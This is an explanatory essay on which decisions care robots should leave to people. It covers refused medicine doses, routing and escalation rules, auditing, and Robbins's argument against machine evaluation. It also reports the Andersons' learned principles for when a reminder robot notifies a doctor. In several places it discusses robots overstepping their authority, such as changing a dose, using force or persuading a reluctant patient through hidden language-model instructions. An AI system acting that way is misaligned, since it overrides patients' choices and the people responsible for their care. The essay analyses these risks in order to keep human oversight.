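# Which decisions care and retail robots should leave to people, and how the rules for this are written, enforced and audited

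## Robots in homes, care homes and shops, and the decisions they meet

An embodied agent is a machine with sensors and a body that chooses some of its own actions in a physical place. Examples include a robot that reminds a man with dementia to drink water and one that leads a customer to the right shelf. Most of what these machines do in a day raises no question of values, but they occasionally face a values-laden decision, one that the facts alone do not settle because somebody has to rank competing values. When someone refuses a dose of medicine, for example, their safety conflicts with their freedom to refuse.

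Designers and care providers can settle in advance who does the ranking. A routing rule sets which decisions the machine may make on its own and which it must pass to a named person or role, such as a daughter or a duty nurse. Escalation means passing a decision or an alarm to that person. A sensible routing rule depends a good deal on what the machine can do, and the machines in use in 2025 and 2026 differed widely.

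### The machines in use

Medicine dispensers are the simplest of these robots. They are locked containers that release pills at set times and, in many models, alert a relative or a care service about a missed dose. A dispenser can only open or stay locked, but with medicines that is often the decision that matters, so it can meet the same refusal as a humanoid robot. Shops and pharmacies use robots for narrow jobs, such as scanning shelves, guiding customers or picking packs from a storeroom for staff to hand over.

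Reminder and monitoring robots mostly talk. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older adults, gives reminders and checks in on its owner's wellbeing. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch were recruiting older people to use it (UTMB, 2026). Other robots run therapy sessions. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot that delivers cognitive stimulation therapy into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions. Although the robot works autonomously, relatives often helped start sessions.

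A few research robots deal with medicine directly. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid 1.21 metres tall, to give graded help: first a spoken reminder, then speech with pointing, and finally an escort to the pill bottle with step-by-step instructions. They tested it in a laboratory on 12 healthy adults, who found the bottle in about 30 seconds with full guidance and about 92 seconds with spoken help alone. The bottle was empty and the task ended when the cap came off, so participants had no reason to refuse.

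Even so, Pepper's design already addresses refusal. A language model conducts the conversation, and its instructions cover users who become reluctant, with the stated aim of keeping them engaged and motivated to finish the task. Gangaraju and colleagues also want to preserve the user's autonomy. But an instruction to motivate a reluctant person favours taking the pill, and it settles part of a values-laden question in text that the patient will probably never see.

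Robots that converse through a language model are now common in care research. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that the model usually supplies the conversation while the robot's older movement controls remain largely unchanged. They also found that few studies report how these systems fail, or how caregivers should step in when a system is uncertain.

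Some care robots can move around, and some of these also have an arm. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre-tall robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring patients water or guide them to treatment. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. The Californian company Hello Robot launched it in May 2026 at nearly $30,000. The company does not yet sell it for individual use, but its *Stretch Assist* page invites a small number of people to try it at home with the company's engineers and an occupational therapist.

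### A household in New Hampshire

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a Stretch 4 that works in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire, as part of a University of New Hampshire pilot. Both are 59. Brian has dementia and has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda looks after him and uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day the robot, which they call Robbie, rolls out and prompts him. It asks whether he wants to exercise now, waits for a yes or no, and plays a workout video on its screen if he agrees.

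The robot's care protocol hangs on the couple's wall. It covers exercise, meals, medicine reminders, the evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. It is narrower than a care plan, which is the agreed record of what support a person receives, from whom, how often and why. Brenda remains Brian's caregiver, but she can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. If he refused something while she was out, the robot would receive the refusal before she did.

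*Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same research group divides the work between robot, caregiver and laboratory. The group placed an earlier model, Stretch 3, with five couples for between one and six months. In four of the couples, one partner had dementia. The software combines sensor readings to identify the current situation (the person is in the living room, the robot is docked, it is time for exercise), and a planner then determines whether to start a care service. Caregivers set the goals in consultation with their partners and scored progress every month. The researchers wrote the protocols and monitored the robot's technical condition remotely. Graduate students maintain the robot, according to *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025).

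Caregivers trusted the robot with selected tasks or for limited periods, but did not expect it to take over responsibility for care. They ranked medicine reminders high, because a missed dose can have immediate consequences. They also found the robot far less effective when the person with dementia resisted. It is hard to say how much less, because Arthanat and colleagues had excluded couples in which the person receiving care was non-compliant, or had a history of anger or aggression that endangered people or equipment. The trial therefore left out many of the refusals that a routing rule most needs to handle. A university announcement, UNH (2026), goes beyond this evidence in saying that the robot ensures people comply with its prompts. Arthanat and colleagues describe a more modest system, in which cameras recognise whether someone has eaten or taken medicine and the couple can confirm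 it on a checklist.

Two cases from the project show that even ordinary prompts involve value judgments. One man was at high risk of falling when he got out of bed, so the team stationed the robot near the bedroom to warn him not to stand and to alert his wife. The warning kept him in bed twice. The protocol put his safety above his freedom to get up, a ranking that people had chosen before the robot gave any warning and that few would object to. Another participant asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes on walks. Sanborn reported that the man later found it intrusive, since he knew he could manage his own shoes. A preference written into a protocol can be out of date a month later.

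### What a body changes

*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, covers 93 papers on AI systems for monitoring patients and supporting people at home. Most of the systems were software, wearables or home sensors, and 16 had a physical body. The review rates each system's agency, meaning its demonstrated authority to select, prepare, trigger or carry out an action that affects care. Conversation or machine learning alone did not raise a system's rating.

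| Level | What the system does | With a body (16) | Without a body (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or relays data, with no decision support | 1 | 3 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people keep authority over care actions | 6 | 61 |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action that needs a person's authorisation or supervision | 6 | 8 |
| A3 | Carries out a care action without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | 3 | 5 |

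Nine of the 16 embodied systems (56%) reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the other 77 (17%), so embodied systems were a little over three times as likely to reach those levels. Ragusa and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.33 (p = 0.002), which is larger because it compares odds (9 to 7 against 13 to 64) rather than proportions. The odds ratio is imprecise because there were only 16 robots, and a standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 2 to 20.

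The review included a robot prototype only if it belonged to a larger system that linked sensing and inference to monitoring, decision support, action or oversight. The result therefore describes robots in monitored care and should not be generalized to all care robots.

None of the 16 embodied systems had reached sustained use. The four systems in the review that had were all at A1, where people keep authority over care. Ragusa and colleagues treat ElliQ as a boundary case. It has reached commercial and public-sector use, but as a consumer device that its makers do not intend for diagnosis, treatment or triage. Users can choose to share a weekly report with a clinician, who decides on any clinical response. Robots seem to reach lasting use in homes more easily when they have no authority over treatment.

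Having a body changes what happens when a robot's decision is wrong, though it does not by itself give the robot authority, as the seven robots at A0 and A1 show. Monitoring software that misjudges a patient may raise a false alarm or miss a decline, but a nurse who reads the screen still has a chance to catch the error. A robot can act on the same misjudgement in someone's home by approaching them, prompting them to take medicine or supporting them badly as they walk. This can injure the person or damage their relationship with the people who care for them.

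A robot must also decide when to act. A clinician can take time to interpret an uncertain prediction, but a robot in the room has to choose right then whether to interrupt, move, hand over or keep quiet. Papers do not always report how a system's actions are governed. In 24 of the 93 papers, Ragusa and colleagues found either no mechanism for this or too little information to tell, and two of the eight A3 systems were among them. This is a gap in reporting, and the safeguards may have existed, but a care provider choosing a robot cannot rely on them without a description.

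### One refused dose, step by step

Suppose a robot offers an evening dose of medicine to a woman who, unlike the Marquises, lives alone, and she says no. The case is invented, but the robots described above can already do almost everything it requires. Her answer could mean that she has already taken the pill, that the last one made her sick, that she misheard the question, or that she has thought about it and does not want the medicine. A sensor or a phone call might establish which of these is true, but not whether she should be allowed to take the risk of skipping the dose.

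From her refusal to the final check on how everyone handled it, the decision passes through eight steps:

1. The robot's software recognises her answer as a refusal of medicine, which is a different kind of decision from a reminder she did not hear.
2. The software applies the routing rule for refusals, which states whether the machine may respond alone or must involve a person.
3. A check that is separate from the robot's planner allows its next action or blocks it, an arrangement known as runtime enforcement.
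4. The robot holds, which means that it does nothing hard to undo while the question is open.
5. The robot hands the decision over to the person whom the rule names, together with the facts that person needs.
6. That person decides, preferably after talking to the woman herself.
7. The system records what she said, which rule applied, who decided and when.
8. An auditor later searches the records for missed escalations, which the machine should have passed to a person but took itself, and for needless ones, which it passed on although it was entitled to decide.

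An early mistake can make every later step look correct. If the software interprets a person's refusal as a request to wait, it doesn't apply the rule for refusals, nobody gets a call, and the record shows no problem.

The New Hampshire system contains parts of this sequence. Its planner determines when a situation calls for a prompt, and the system can alert a caregiver and keeps a text log of commands and robot activity for debugging. Its oversight module checks that the other modules are working, but a robot that works correctly can still do something it has no permission to do.

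### Two meanings of "override"

People who work with medicines and people who work with robots mean different things by "override". A medication override is a departure from the ordinary medicine routine, such as giving, withholding or releasing a dose despite a refusal, a schedule or a missing check. A human override is a person's power to change what a machine has decided or recommended. Ragusa and colleagues list override, in this second sense, among the safeguards a care system needs.

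A medication override and a human override can occur separately or together. If the robot's software releases the woman's evening dose three hours late without any human involvement, that is only a medication override. If her daughter switches off the exercise prompts, that is a human override that leaves the medicine routine unchanged. A nurse who unlocks a dose that the robot had locked away at the end of its time window does both.

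The ambiguity can cause harm in a written rule. "Only a nurse may override" could mean that the robot must never depart from the medicine schedule without a nurse's approval. It could equally mean that only a nurse may overrule the robot, in which case the woman who has just said no could not tell it to stop asking.

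## Which decisions should go to a person

How a refused dose is handled and audited depends on an earlier choice about which decisions should go to a person. A robot that phones a nurse about every reminder saves nobody any work, so a care provider needs a way to sort decisions before they arise.

### Five criteria

Five features of a decision could each be a reason to give it to a person:

- It ranks competing values.
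- Law or professional duty reserves it to someone, such as a prescriber.
- It could cause grave or irreversible harm.
- The person affected objects.
- It changes a standing arrangement, such as a care plan, instead of carrying it out.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) has a similar list for decisions by public institutions. Its "non-delegable core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment in context. An accountable human has to make these, however capable the software is. The principle applies directly to some care decisions, such as a council cutting someone's disability support, but not to those a daughter makes when she helps her mother.

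Under the broadest criterion, a decision goes to a person if it ranks competing values and nobody entitled to rank them has already done so for cases of that kind. Without the second condition, almost every decision would go to a person. Even an eight o'clock medicine reminder interrupts someone's evening for the sake of her health. Robots have given such reminders for years (Gangaraju and colleagues mention Pearl, an early nursing robot that did so), and nobody needs to approve each one if the user has already accepted that trade-off.

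Decisions that law or professional duty reserves for a person are easier to sort, because the provider can list them in advance and the robot can follow the list without having to recognise a moral problem. But the list will differ between countries and have gaps. For instance, an adult's right to refuse treatment applies directly when someone refuses a dose, but it is unlikely to settle how often a robot may offer the dose again.

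*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) offers a finer scheme for harm, designed for software that supports medicine routines at home. The scheme combines the severity of the consequences with how routine the task is.

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | Automate, with clear feedback | Automate, with immediate undo or review |
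| Rare task | Automate, with review or explanation | Require explicit confirmation first |

Under this scheme, software may send simple reminders by itself and may log a dose if the user can undo the entry. Changing a dose, updating a prescription or sharing data needs stronger confirmation. Undo is less useful on a robot, because a user cannot return a tablet she has swallowed. A routine physical action with serious consequences therefore needs a check beforehand. The risk of harm can also be a reason not to wait for a person. If someone is on the floor with chest pain, waiting for her daughter to answer the phone may cause irreversible harm.

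An objection does not always call for escalation either. If Brian Marquis declines his exercise video, the robot can accept his answer. A person needs to step in when the robot would otherwise carry on despite the objection, or when accepting it could do serious harm. This criterion is weakest for people who rarely object, because their silence is poor evidence of agreement. A man with advanced dementia may turn his head away instead of saying no, and a resident who is used to doing as she is told may never refuse anything.

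Software can often detect a change to a standing arrangement by comparing the proposed action with the care plan. Moving Tuesday's visit from ten to eleven o'clock may be consistent with the plan, while going from daily visits to three a week changes it. But small departures can add up. A robot that cancels a visit whenever someone says she feels fine could halve her visits in a month without anyone deciding to. The software therefore has to compare the plan with the robot's actions over a period, as well as with each single action.

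A robot should usually leave a decision to a person if either the authority to make it is reserved for someone or it involves a change to an existing arrangement. Competing values, possible harm and objections need more interpretation, because their importance depends on what people have already agreed and on the consequences of a delay.

### Why confidence is no substitute for authority

Suppose a robot measures a man's blood pressure every morning and has access to his prescription and test results. His pressure is too low, and the software works out that his doctor would halve one of his tablets. Even if the software is right about every fact and has good grounds for its confidence, it has no authority to halve the tablet, because the prescriber is responsible for the dose and the man has agreed to take what she prescribed. A retired cardiologist next door who knew just as much would have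 no authority either. Both the robot and the neighbour can tell the prescriber what they have noticed.

The 2026 risk analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats recommending an action and carrying it out as separate responsibilities. If a robot is allowed to act directly, people lose a chance to review the action first. A robot may also be technically able to do more than it is authorised to do. For example, a dispenser with a motorised lock can release two tablets whether or not anyone has authorised it to.

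Designers often handle uncertainty with a confidence threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, describes an agent that halts and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. That helps when the facts are in doubt, but it would not stop the robot in the blood pressure example, whose confidence is high. The survey also asks separately about refills and new prescriptions, and about low-risk and high-risk medicines. These distinctions between kinds of decision still matter when the software's confidence is high.

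### Robbins's case against delegating evaluation

The philosopher Scott Robbins draws the line elsewhere, arguing in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that machines should not produce evaluations. Most proposals for meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep real control over what automated systems do, concern the design of the machine or the role of its supervisor. Robbins argues that people must first decide which outputs are appropriate for a machine to produce, a step these proposals skip.

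He gives four reasons:

1. Nobody can establish how effective an evaluating machine is. A carer can check whether a robot was right that a pill box is full, but there is no comparable check on whether it was right that someone *ought* to take the pill.
2. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
3. Machines that evaluate would be in a position to change people's values. A robot that rated residents as "cooperative" might gradually teach the staff what cooperation means.
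4. People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and contemporary AI cannot supply those considerations.

The fourth reason depends most on the state of the technology. Language models now give fluent reasons for their recommendations, but these may not be the reasons that produced the output. The argument about moral agency does not depend on how well machines explain their recommendations. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, supports Robbins's side on different grounds, arguing that the project of building ethics into machines misunderstands what ethics is.

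An earlier version of the argument, in Robbins's *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), is more useful to someone designing a robot. Robbins distinguishes descriptive decisions from two kinds of evaluative ones. Software that labels a man in an image "solitary" and "loitering" is describing him. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative term because it mixes description with judgment, and "bad" is a thin one because it is almost pure judgment. Robbins would let the machine report that the man is alone and loitering, and leave a person to decide whether he is suspicious.

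In care, the corresponding description might be "she said no twice and pushed the cup away", and the thick term might be "non-compliant". If the robot gives a nurse only the label, it makes part of the judgment for her. With the description, she can still ask whether the tablet is too big to swallow.

The distinction is harder to maintain for some other words a care robot needs. "Distressed", "confused" and "at risk" all combine facts with an assessment, and a robot that could use none of them would have difficulty detecting when to call for help. Robbins could reply that people should define the triggers descriptively, for example by having the robot call when someone has been on the floor for two minutes. That works for falls but much less well for distress, which carers often recognise from a tone of voice or a change in someone's habits.

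In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) suggests a narrower rule, that only evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences need explanations. This version suits care better because it lets a robot judge when it would be polite to interrupt, but not whether someone's refusal should count.

### Settling the question in advance

The main reply to Robbins is that people can make the value judgment beforehand and let the machine apply it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) takes this position for military systems, where the stakes are higher than in most care. It holds that humans must make every moral decision, but that machines may carry out moral decisions "premade by humans", only if no autonomous behaviour by the machine influences the outcome of the decision.

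This condition matters for a refused dose. A robot that follows the instruction "offer it once more after half an hour, then tell the nurse" carries out a decision people have made, but it influences the outcome if it chooses the words most likely to change the patient's mind. Pepper comes close to this when it follows its instruction to keep reluctant users motivated.

A more formal version comes from *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), which is about software agents. Institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of approving every action, and the paper proposes the same for AI in the form of a "delegation envelope". This is the set of actions that meet four kinds of condition at once:

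D = {a : semantic(a) ∧ evidentiary(a) ∧ procedural(a) ∧ institutional(a)}

Here *a* is a possible action and ∧ means "and". Suppose a robot could give an evening tablet at five o'clock. The semantic condition might be that five o'clock counts as "evening" in the instruction, and the evidentiary condition might be that there is adequate proof of when the last dose was taken. The procedural condition might require an identity check, and the institutional condition might be that the provider permits robots to give this medicine. If all four hold, the robot may act. It must ask at the edge of the envelope, and escalate or abstain outside it.

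Software often has to infer whether such conditions hold, so the paper adds a probabilistic version that requires greater confidence for more severe actions. Confidence is a legitimate test here because it partly concerns whether the robot has permission to act. A robot that is certain about the man's blood pressure is still outside the envelope if it is equally certain that nobody has authorised it to change his dose.

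In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), some machine ethicists, who want machines to reason about ethics to some degree, reply to an article by Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe. The article distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Its example was Corti, software that advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack and leaves the final decision to the human. The machine ethicists answer that autonomous machines already act in ways that matter ethically, and so need some ethics built in. But they too recommend keeping humans in the loop in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics, and they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders.

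So the two sides would permit much the same robot for most everyday care. Both could accept a robot that repeats an offer under a rule written by people, and both would want a person involved in disputed cases. Their disagreement matters most in cases the rule's writers did not foresee. A decision made in advance can also become outdated, as the New Hampshire shoe reminders did. Advance decisions are a reasonable basis for a robot's authority if the person can reopen them, and a new objection should normally be enough to do so.

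### What residents, carers and the public want

People in care settings broadly agree that a robot should accept a resident's refusal, but differ over whether it should try to motivate the resident first. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, held interviews and focus groups about a planned robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All groups put the resident's autonomy above the benefit of attending therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff try "at least twice", and doubted that a robot could tell when a third attempt was worthwhile.

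Five residents are too few to establish a general difference, and missing a therapy session is usually less serious than missing a dose. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of setting the number of repeat offers after consulting only staff and relatives.

People agreed less about autonomy when safety was at risk. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy without the robot, but caregivers worried about accidents. One caregiver said safety should come first because some residents cannot assess the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel also report earlier focus groups by Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, in which older people and their carers said autonomy should have priority except where safety was at risk.

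In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed four family caregivers, three professional caregivers and seven practitioners, such as nurses and an occupational therapist. Twelve of the 14 were generally open to a robot that helps people with dementia who lose track of time or place. Ten stressed that a caregiver must be involved in certain situations, including those with a safety risk or uncertainty, and did not expect a robot to replace human decisions when the risk was higher.

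The same interviews also include reasons to limit alerts. Caregivers sometimes don't correct a confused person because doing so would upset them, so an alert about every confused remark would often be unnecessary. Seven participants suggested that a caregiver's tolerance for the system strongly affects whether they keep using it. Eight described disorientation as a particular problem at night, when fewer staff and relatives are available to take a call. Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview anyone with dementia.

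In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of possible AI agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and a relative who cared for them. Some participants in decline suggested that an agent that knew them well could advocate for them once they could no longer do it themselves. This complicates any rule that automatically sends decisions to a relative, because participants like these may want the agent to speak up for them to that same relative. An agent could present someone's earlier wishes to the family without gaining the authority to decide.

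The largest experiments are on forced medication. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. Participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes their medicine. The nurse either forces the dose or respects the refusal. In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library judged the robot that used force about one point more harshly, on a seven-point scale, than the human who did so. They judged the robot and the human equally when the nurse respected the refusal.

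The later experiments tested whether something other than the use of force explained the gap. The gap persisted when the story described the robot as competent, when the patient survived, and when the doctor giving the order was an AI. Participants generally preferred nurses who respected the refusal, though they rated an incompetent human nurse slightly higher for following the order than for disobeying it.

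These results are evidence against letting robots use force to carry out decisions that people made in advance. The robot in the story was following a doctor's order, and participants still objected when it used force. But the medicine was helpful rather than strictly necessary, and participants might have answered differently about a life-saving dose. The experiments also measured moral approval of fictional nurses, which is not the same as what patients would accept in practice.

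Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the same story. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. They were divided over whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought force was worse from a human, who would know what they were doing. Many said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons, and one pointed out that the nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant.

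Less drastic automation can also reduce trust. Researchers You and Zhou tested three versions of their medicine software with 53 participants and interviewed 11 older adults. One version asked for confirmation before logging a dose, another logged it automatically but offered an undo button, and the third was fully automatic. The fully automatic version interrupted people less, but they rated it lower on autonomy, trust, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. Participants preferred automation that saved routine effort and still let them correct it.

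People disagree more about what relatives should learn. For *Exploring governance tensions of disruptive technologies* (2021), Dickinson, Smith and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand: 13 government officials, 12 academics and other experts, five care providers and five technology suppliers. None of them took part as users of care robots. One official, who had done research with older people, said that most of them would give up some privacy to be left alone. Under this arrangement, a daughter could know that her mother's house was two degrees colder than usual, but could not act on it until the cold became dangerous. A supplier was less comfortable with this, and argued that a parent who falls without injury may not want the children to know. Another interviewee recalled a nursing home where bed sensors had revealed residents' sex lives to their children, some of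 whom tried to stop it.

People also disagree about physical contact with robots. Some of the people Dickinson and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable with robots touching anyone. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. The caregivers were generally positive, particularly about logistics and physically demanding work, but they also raised the need for human oversight. Neither study asked the people who would be lifted, and the caregivers may have been more positive partly because they do the lifting themselves.

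### Defaults for twelve care decisions

The defaults below apply the five criteria to common decisions. "A person" can mean the person receiving care, who is often the right one to ask. Defaults marked "Inference" follow from the criteria or from a similar case, but no study or framework directly supports them.

| Decision | Default | Criterion that sets it | What would change it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
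| Reminding someone of a due dose | Machine | None, once the person has agreed to reminders | The person wants them to stop, or they cause distress | You and Zhou, on software |
| Re-offering a refused dose | Machine, up to an agreed limit; then a nurse or carer | Objection | The person has asked it not to repeat offers, or a delay is dangerous | Inference from Zhong and Schmiedel, on therapy sessions |
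| Withholding a due dose | Nurse or prescriber | Professional duty; possible harm | The prescriber has written an instruction for that situation | Inference |
| Giving a dose early | Nurse or prescriber | Professional duty; possible harm | The prescription allows a time window | Inference |
| Changing a dose | Prescriber, with the patient's agreement | Professional duty; changed arrangement | The prescriber has set a range and a rule for moving within it | You and Zhou on the need for confirmation; inference on who gives it |
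| Hiding medicine in food | People with legal authority to decide; never the machine | Objection; law | The person knows and agrees, so nobody is hiding it | Inference |
| Changing how often carers visit | The person, with whoever manages the care plan | Changed arrangement | The plan lets the machine reschedule single visits | Inference |
| Reducing disability support | An accountable official, after hearing the person | Changed arrangement; competing values | Nothing gives this decision to the machine | *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, on public decisions |
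| Requesting more support | The person; the machine may send the request | Competing values: help and privacy | The person has given standing permission, or is in danger | Inference |
| Calling an ambulance against a refusal | A nurse or carer, immediately | Objection; grave harm | The person stops responding, or nobody answers in time | Inference from Akinrintoyo and Salomons, on safety risks |
| Restraining someone | People with legal authority to decide; never the machine | Objection; law; grave harm | Nothing gives this decision to the machine | Inference from Laakasuo and colleagues, on forced medication |
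| Telling relatives | The person, in advance | Competing values: safety and privacy | A danger for which the person has agreed to an alert | You and Zhou, on software |

The rules for support decisions deliberately treat cuts more strictly than requests for more help. If software cuts a man's hours by mistake, he may have nobody to get him out of bed, whereas an assessor only loses some time when a robot helps him ask for support he turns out not to need. Asking still carries a smaller risk for him, because it can reveal a decline that he wanted to keep private, so by default he decides whether to ask.

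The hardest decision is whether to call an ambulance for someone who objects. The objection is a reason to involve another person, but the robot should not wait long for one if the harm could be grave. A woman who has slipped, is thinking clearly and says she does not want an ambulance has a strong claim to be left at home. Her refusal counts for less if she has hit her head and cannot say what day it is. A robot may be unable to tell the difference, so the decision should go to someone who can talk to her. She can also say beforehand what she wants to happen if nobody can be reached.

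The definition of restraint by a robot should cover more than physical contact, because a robot parked in a doorway can confine someone in a wheelchair without touching them. A person can ignore a spoken warning, so the New Hampshire robot that warned a man not to stand up was not restraining him in this sense. But the difference may be small for someone with dementia who obeys any firm voice, and the people who set up such a warning should check from time to time whether the person still feels free to get up.

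## How a routing rule is written for a refused dose

The default for a refused dose, which is to repeat the offer up to an agreed limit and then call a nurse or carer, is too vague for software to follow. Somebody has to define how much a missed dose matters, how long the robot may wait, whom it calls and what it must not do in the meantime. Researchers have tried both having a program learn these details from examples and writing them as formal rules.

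### A principle learned from ethicists' answers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with a dilemma that human health workers face when a competent adult refuses a treatment. The worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on this choice and does not include forcing the treatment as an option.

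The program scores both actions on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Scores run from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for instance because the patient is misinformed, pressured by others or irrationally afraid. This leaves 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them, using answers they believed ethicists agree on.

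| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again (harm, good, autonomy) | Accept (harm, good, autonomy) | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
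| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself the cancer is gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Adding up the scores would give the wrong answer in the antibiotic case. Trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2, but the ethicists' answer is to accept. Weighting the duties differently cannot get both this case and the chemotherapy case right. The antibiotic case comes out right only if autonomy weighs more than four-thirds as much as the other two duties combined, and the chemotherapy case only if it weighs less than those two combined.

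MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical conditions that fit every example. It subtracts one action's scores from the other's and learns how large or small each difference may be. Under the principle it learned, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that this principle also covers the other 14 cases.

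### When the reminder robot calls the doctor

The Andersons later gave a principle of this kind to a humanoid robot called Nao. *The ethical robot*, a University of Connecticut news release (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010), says Nao works out how often to remind someone about medicine and when to tell a doctor about a refusal. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons write that Nao was, to their knowledge, the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

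The Nao robot can walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, who would typically be a doctor. The overseer first enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop, along with the greatest benefit of taking the dose and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. The robot uses these entries to recalculate its scores as time passes. Contacting the doctor straight after a refusal may only intrude, because there may be no harm to prevent yet, but doing so some hours later may prevent real harm.

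Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a principle for this decision. Take the scores for notifying the overseer and subtract the scores for not notifying. The robot should notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The difference on harm is at least 1.
- The difference on benefit is at least 3.
- The difference on harm is at least −1, on benefit at least −3 and on autonomy at least −1.

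The table applies the principle to three moments after a refusal. The last row is Anderson and Anderson's own example, with a benefit score of zero added. The other two rows cover milder situations.

| Situation | Notify (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Do not notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is at stake yet | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Do not notify |
| The patient would be slightly more comfortable with the dose | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, 2, −2 | Do not notify |
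| Missing the dose would now cause some harm | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | 2, 0, −2 | Notify |

The first condition ignores autonomy. If the man with religious objections refused his antibiotic in front of this robot, the robot would tell his doctor, even though MedEthEx would have advised the doctor to accept his decision. The two outcomes are compatible because the robot cannot tell whether his refusal is fully autonomous, while the doctor can ask him. The Andersons' principle works here as a routing rule because it determines when the robot must tell a person about the refusal, but not what that person should do.

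Notifying someone is still an intrusion. A later version of the robot weighs seven duties, including keeping its battery charged and honouring its commitments. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives illustrative scores in which warning the patient lowers autonomy by one point and notifying the overseer lowers it by two. That order seems right, since a warning stays between the robot and the patient.

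### The objection that the principle inherits its cases

The learned principle can be no better than the answers it was learned from. If the ethicist had judged that a doctor should keep trying to persuade the man who refused the antibiotic, because his life was at stake, the program would have learned a principle that let grave harm outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. It would have detected no inconsistency in its four cases.

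Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any use of ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's moral judgments, and they argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. Their evidence about professionals is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave in line with their own beliefs, not their intuitions about cases.

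The Andersons have a test for a learned principle, called an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the machine's answers with an ethicist's answers to the same dilemmas. A high score would show that the principle captures what ethicists think, but not whether the ethicists share a mistake or whether patients agree with them.

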